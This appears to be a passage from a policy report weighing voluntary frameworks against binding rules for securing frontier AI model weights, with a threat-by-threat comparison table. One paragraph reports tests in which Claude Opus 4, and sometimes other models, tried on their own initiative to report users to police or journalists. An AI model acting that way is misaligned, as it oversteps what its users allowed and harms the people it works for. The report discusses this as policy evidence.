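Speed is probably the most common argument for voluntary frameworks. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time, because the technology advances faster than policymakers can respond. The electricity industry's 40-year wait for binding rules seems to support this. But TSA, which left its voluntary pipeline guidelines unrevised from 2011 to 2018, later wrote a binding directive in three weeks. It could move that fast because it already had the legal power. No American agency has similar power over AI developers' security, so Congress would have to grant it before any agency could act as quickly.

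Companies may also speak more openly to officials who can't punish them. Egan and colleagues at the think tank CNAS say that voluntary sharing has "worked so far", though unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic said that British and American government testers had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks.

But openness can hurt the company that tries it first. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that, in tests that encouraged the model to take initiative, Claude Opus 4 often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Researchers later found that other companies' models sometimes did the same, but Anthropic's model had seemed riskier because Anthropic had looked for the problem and published it.

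Egan and colleagues also report that a frontier developer received legal advice not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because helping might lead to liability or regulation. Opponents of binding rules can fairly argue that the fear of regulation makes companies secretive. Supporters can reply that if every company had to disclose its test results, none would look worse for being honest. The pipeline case raises a further practical problem, because a company that hasn't kept logs can't share them, however willing it is.

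Agencies can issue binding rules in secret, which weakens another argument for voluntary schemes, that officials can put classified details in them but not in a public law. TSA kept its second pipeline directive from the public, according to JD Supra's *TSA's Pipeline of Cybersecurity*, and pipeline companies still had to obey it. Secrecy has a drawback in either kind of scheme. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public can't comment on the classified criteria in the June 2026 order.

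AI companies understand their own systems better than most officials do, so an industry body might find cheap measures that a regulator would miss, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge. But expertise isn't enough, as the payment card industry shows. It writes its own security standard, yet independent tests found that some of the scanning tools used to check businesses missed known flaws. As a result, some businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

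Detailed rules can also lead a company to do only what an inspector will check. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose much of an open campus, when controlling who enters the building would work better. Regulators can avoid this by setting a goal and letting companies choose the method, but then an inspector has to judge whether the method is good enough. That is hard if the goal is to keep out a foreign intelligence service the inspector has never seen at work.

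Critics of regulation also worry that it will slow American developers while China's continue unhindered. Egan and colleagues cite Europe, whose organisations contributed to almost a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 per cent in 2024. They partly blame Europe's many technology rules. But most of those rules have little to do with protecting model weights, and the decline began before the EU's AI Act took effect. A more relevant warning is that some small American defence contractors avoid military work because the security requirements cost too much. A rule that applied only to the richest AI developers would avoid most of that problem.

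### The case for binding rules

A spy who wants a frontier model can choose the company with the weakest defences. Suppose five American developers have equally good models, and a state tries to steal all five. Four of the developers each have a 5 per cent chance of losing their weights, and the fifth, which has ignored every voluntary standard, has a 50 per cent chance. If the attempts are independent, the state has about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one model.

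If the four careful companies each cut their risk to 1 per cent, the state's chance of success falls only to 52 per cent. If the fifth company meets the others' original standard, it falls to 23 per cent. Voluntary programmes tend to attract companies that already care about security, while a binding rule can also cover the fifth. But an American rule can't bind a foreign developer with an equally good model, and it wouldn't cover an American developer below the legal threshold.

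Binding rules can also give inspectors the right to check companies' claims, which would help honest companies too. Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that suspicion between competitors can lead them to cut corners, so developers need to provide evidence that others can believe. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but auditors found in 2019 that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Those findings led to the outside checks that the Pentagon is now phasing in.

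The Pentagon's security rules were already binding when those contractors broke them, but there was no independent check on compliance. A government can provide such checks in a voluntary scheme if companies let inspectors in, and it can fail to provide them under binding rules, as it has in health care. A shortage of reviewers can also lead people to bypass the rules. When the federal programme that approves cloud services fell behind, some agencies used services it had not approved.

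Finally, a law should last longer than a company's promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its plan to reach roughly SL4 without breaking any law, and a new chief executive at any developer could drop a similar commitment. Mandatory electricity standards have remained in place through several presidencies and many changes of utility executives.

Governments also abandon binding rules. The chemical-plant programme ended because Congress didn't renew it. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but a new majority withdrew the ruling that November. The voluntary model-testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the same change of government, though officials renegotiated them. A statute without an expiry date would be the most durable arrangement, but it would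 still need money for inspectors.

### Which works better against each threat?

Voluntary cooperation is most likely to work when the company would suffer most of the harm. A developer loses customers to a competitor that distils its model, so the developer already has a strong reason to stop distillation. It has less reason to prevent a state from using its model to hack a bank, because the bank suffers most of the damage.

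| Threat | What voluntary cooperation offers | What binding rules offer | Which probably does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Red-team tests, intelligence and technical help for willing companies | A minimum level of protection and inspections at every covered developer | Binding rules for the minimum; state help against the most capable hackers |
| Insiders | Staff vetting; support for employees under foreign pressure | Limits on access, with records that inspectors can check; prison for thieves | Binding rules, by a small margin |
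| Distillation | Quick exchange of suspicious account and payment details | Legal protection for companies that share; sanctions on distillers | Voluntary cooperation |
| Misuse through accounts | Warnings about known state hackers; early access for defenders | Compulsory identity checks and incident reports | Voluntary cooperation for finding hackers; binding rules for companies that don't look for them |

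Whether binding rules protect better than voluntary frameworks against theft and insiders depends on what the rules require. A law that let each developer set its own level of protection would add little. Even strict rules would miss some insiders. Peter Williams worked in the defence industry, which has more binding security rules than most, yet he stole eight hacking tools from his employer.

A rule that told developers exactly how to detect accounts used for distillation would soon be out of date, because distillers can change their methods within days. The law can do more by letting developers compare evidence without fear of antitrust lawsuits. Compulsory identity checks could help against both distillation and misuse, but would not stop a state hacker who downloads an open model.

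### Voluntary standards that later become law

Governments can start with voluntary standards and make them binding later. AI could follow the same path as electricity, with the Frontier Model Forum drafting security standards and a federal agency approving and enforcing them. The agency would need its own experts, because companies that expect a voluntary standard to become law have a reason to keep it weak. However, a company that already has strong security might want a tough standard to raise its competitors' costs.

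Egan and colleagues propose that the White House science office work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory information-sharing and model testing, in case the voluntary arrangements fail. Congress could grant the necessary powers in advance, so that an agency could act within weeks, as TSA did after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

It is hard to decide when voluntary security has failed. If the government waits for a confirmed theft, it may not act until years after the model weights were stolen. It could instead act on earlier signs, such as a developer refusing an inspection, or government testers twice copying a file of fake weights out of a developer's systems. Companies would then know in advance what would bring binding rules, but they might stop volunteering for tests.

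A voluntary framework can also gain legal force without a new law. Ropes & Gray warns that if most developers join the June order's framework, it could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts and business partners expect. A developer that stayed out might then have more trouble defending itself in a lawsuit after a theft. But a court would struggle to apply a framework whose details are secret.

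In June 2026 a frontier developer proposed a more direct route, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then stop states from making their own. The plan would also strengthen CAISI. Developers would have one set of rules, but those rules would not make them protect their weights any better than the state laws do. Agreeing on whom to cover could also take time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disputes over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation, even when governments broadly agreed on what they wanted.

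A better design might make proven measures compulsory and keep experimental ones voluntary for a while. Mitch and colleagues suggest something similar in their enforced model, which combines detailed rules at about SL3 with broader goals for stopping states. The law could first require security logs, outside inspections and limits on staff access, which companies already know how to provide. The government could then pay a developer to try a harder measure, such as running a model on an isolated network, and require it of others only if it worked without severely hindering research. In the invented example, the government would have to offer the first company just over $300 million to try the $500 million defence. Competitors would have little reason to volunteer until the government offered them the same deal, so Congress would have to decide early whether to subsidise only the first company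 or all of them.
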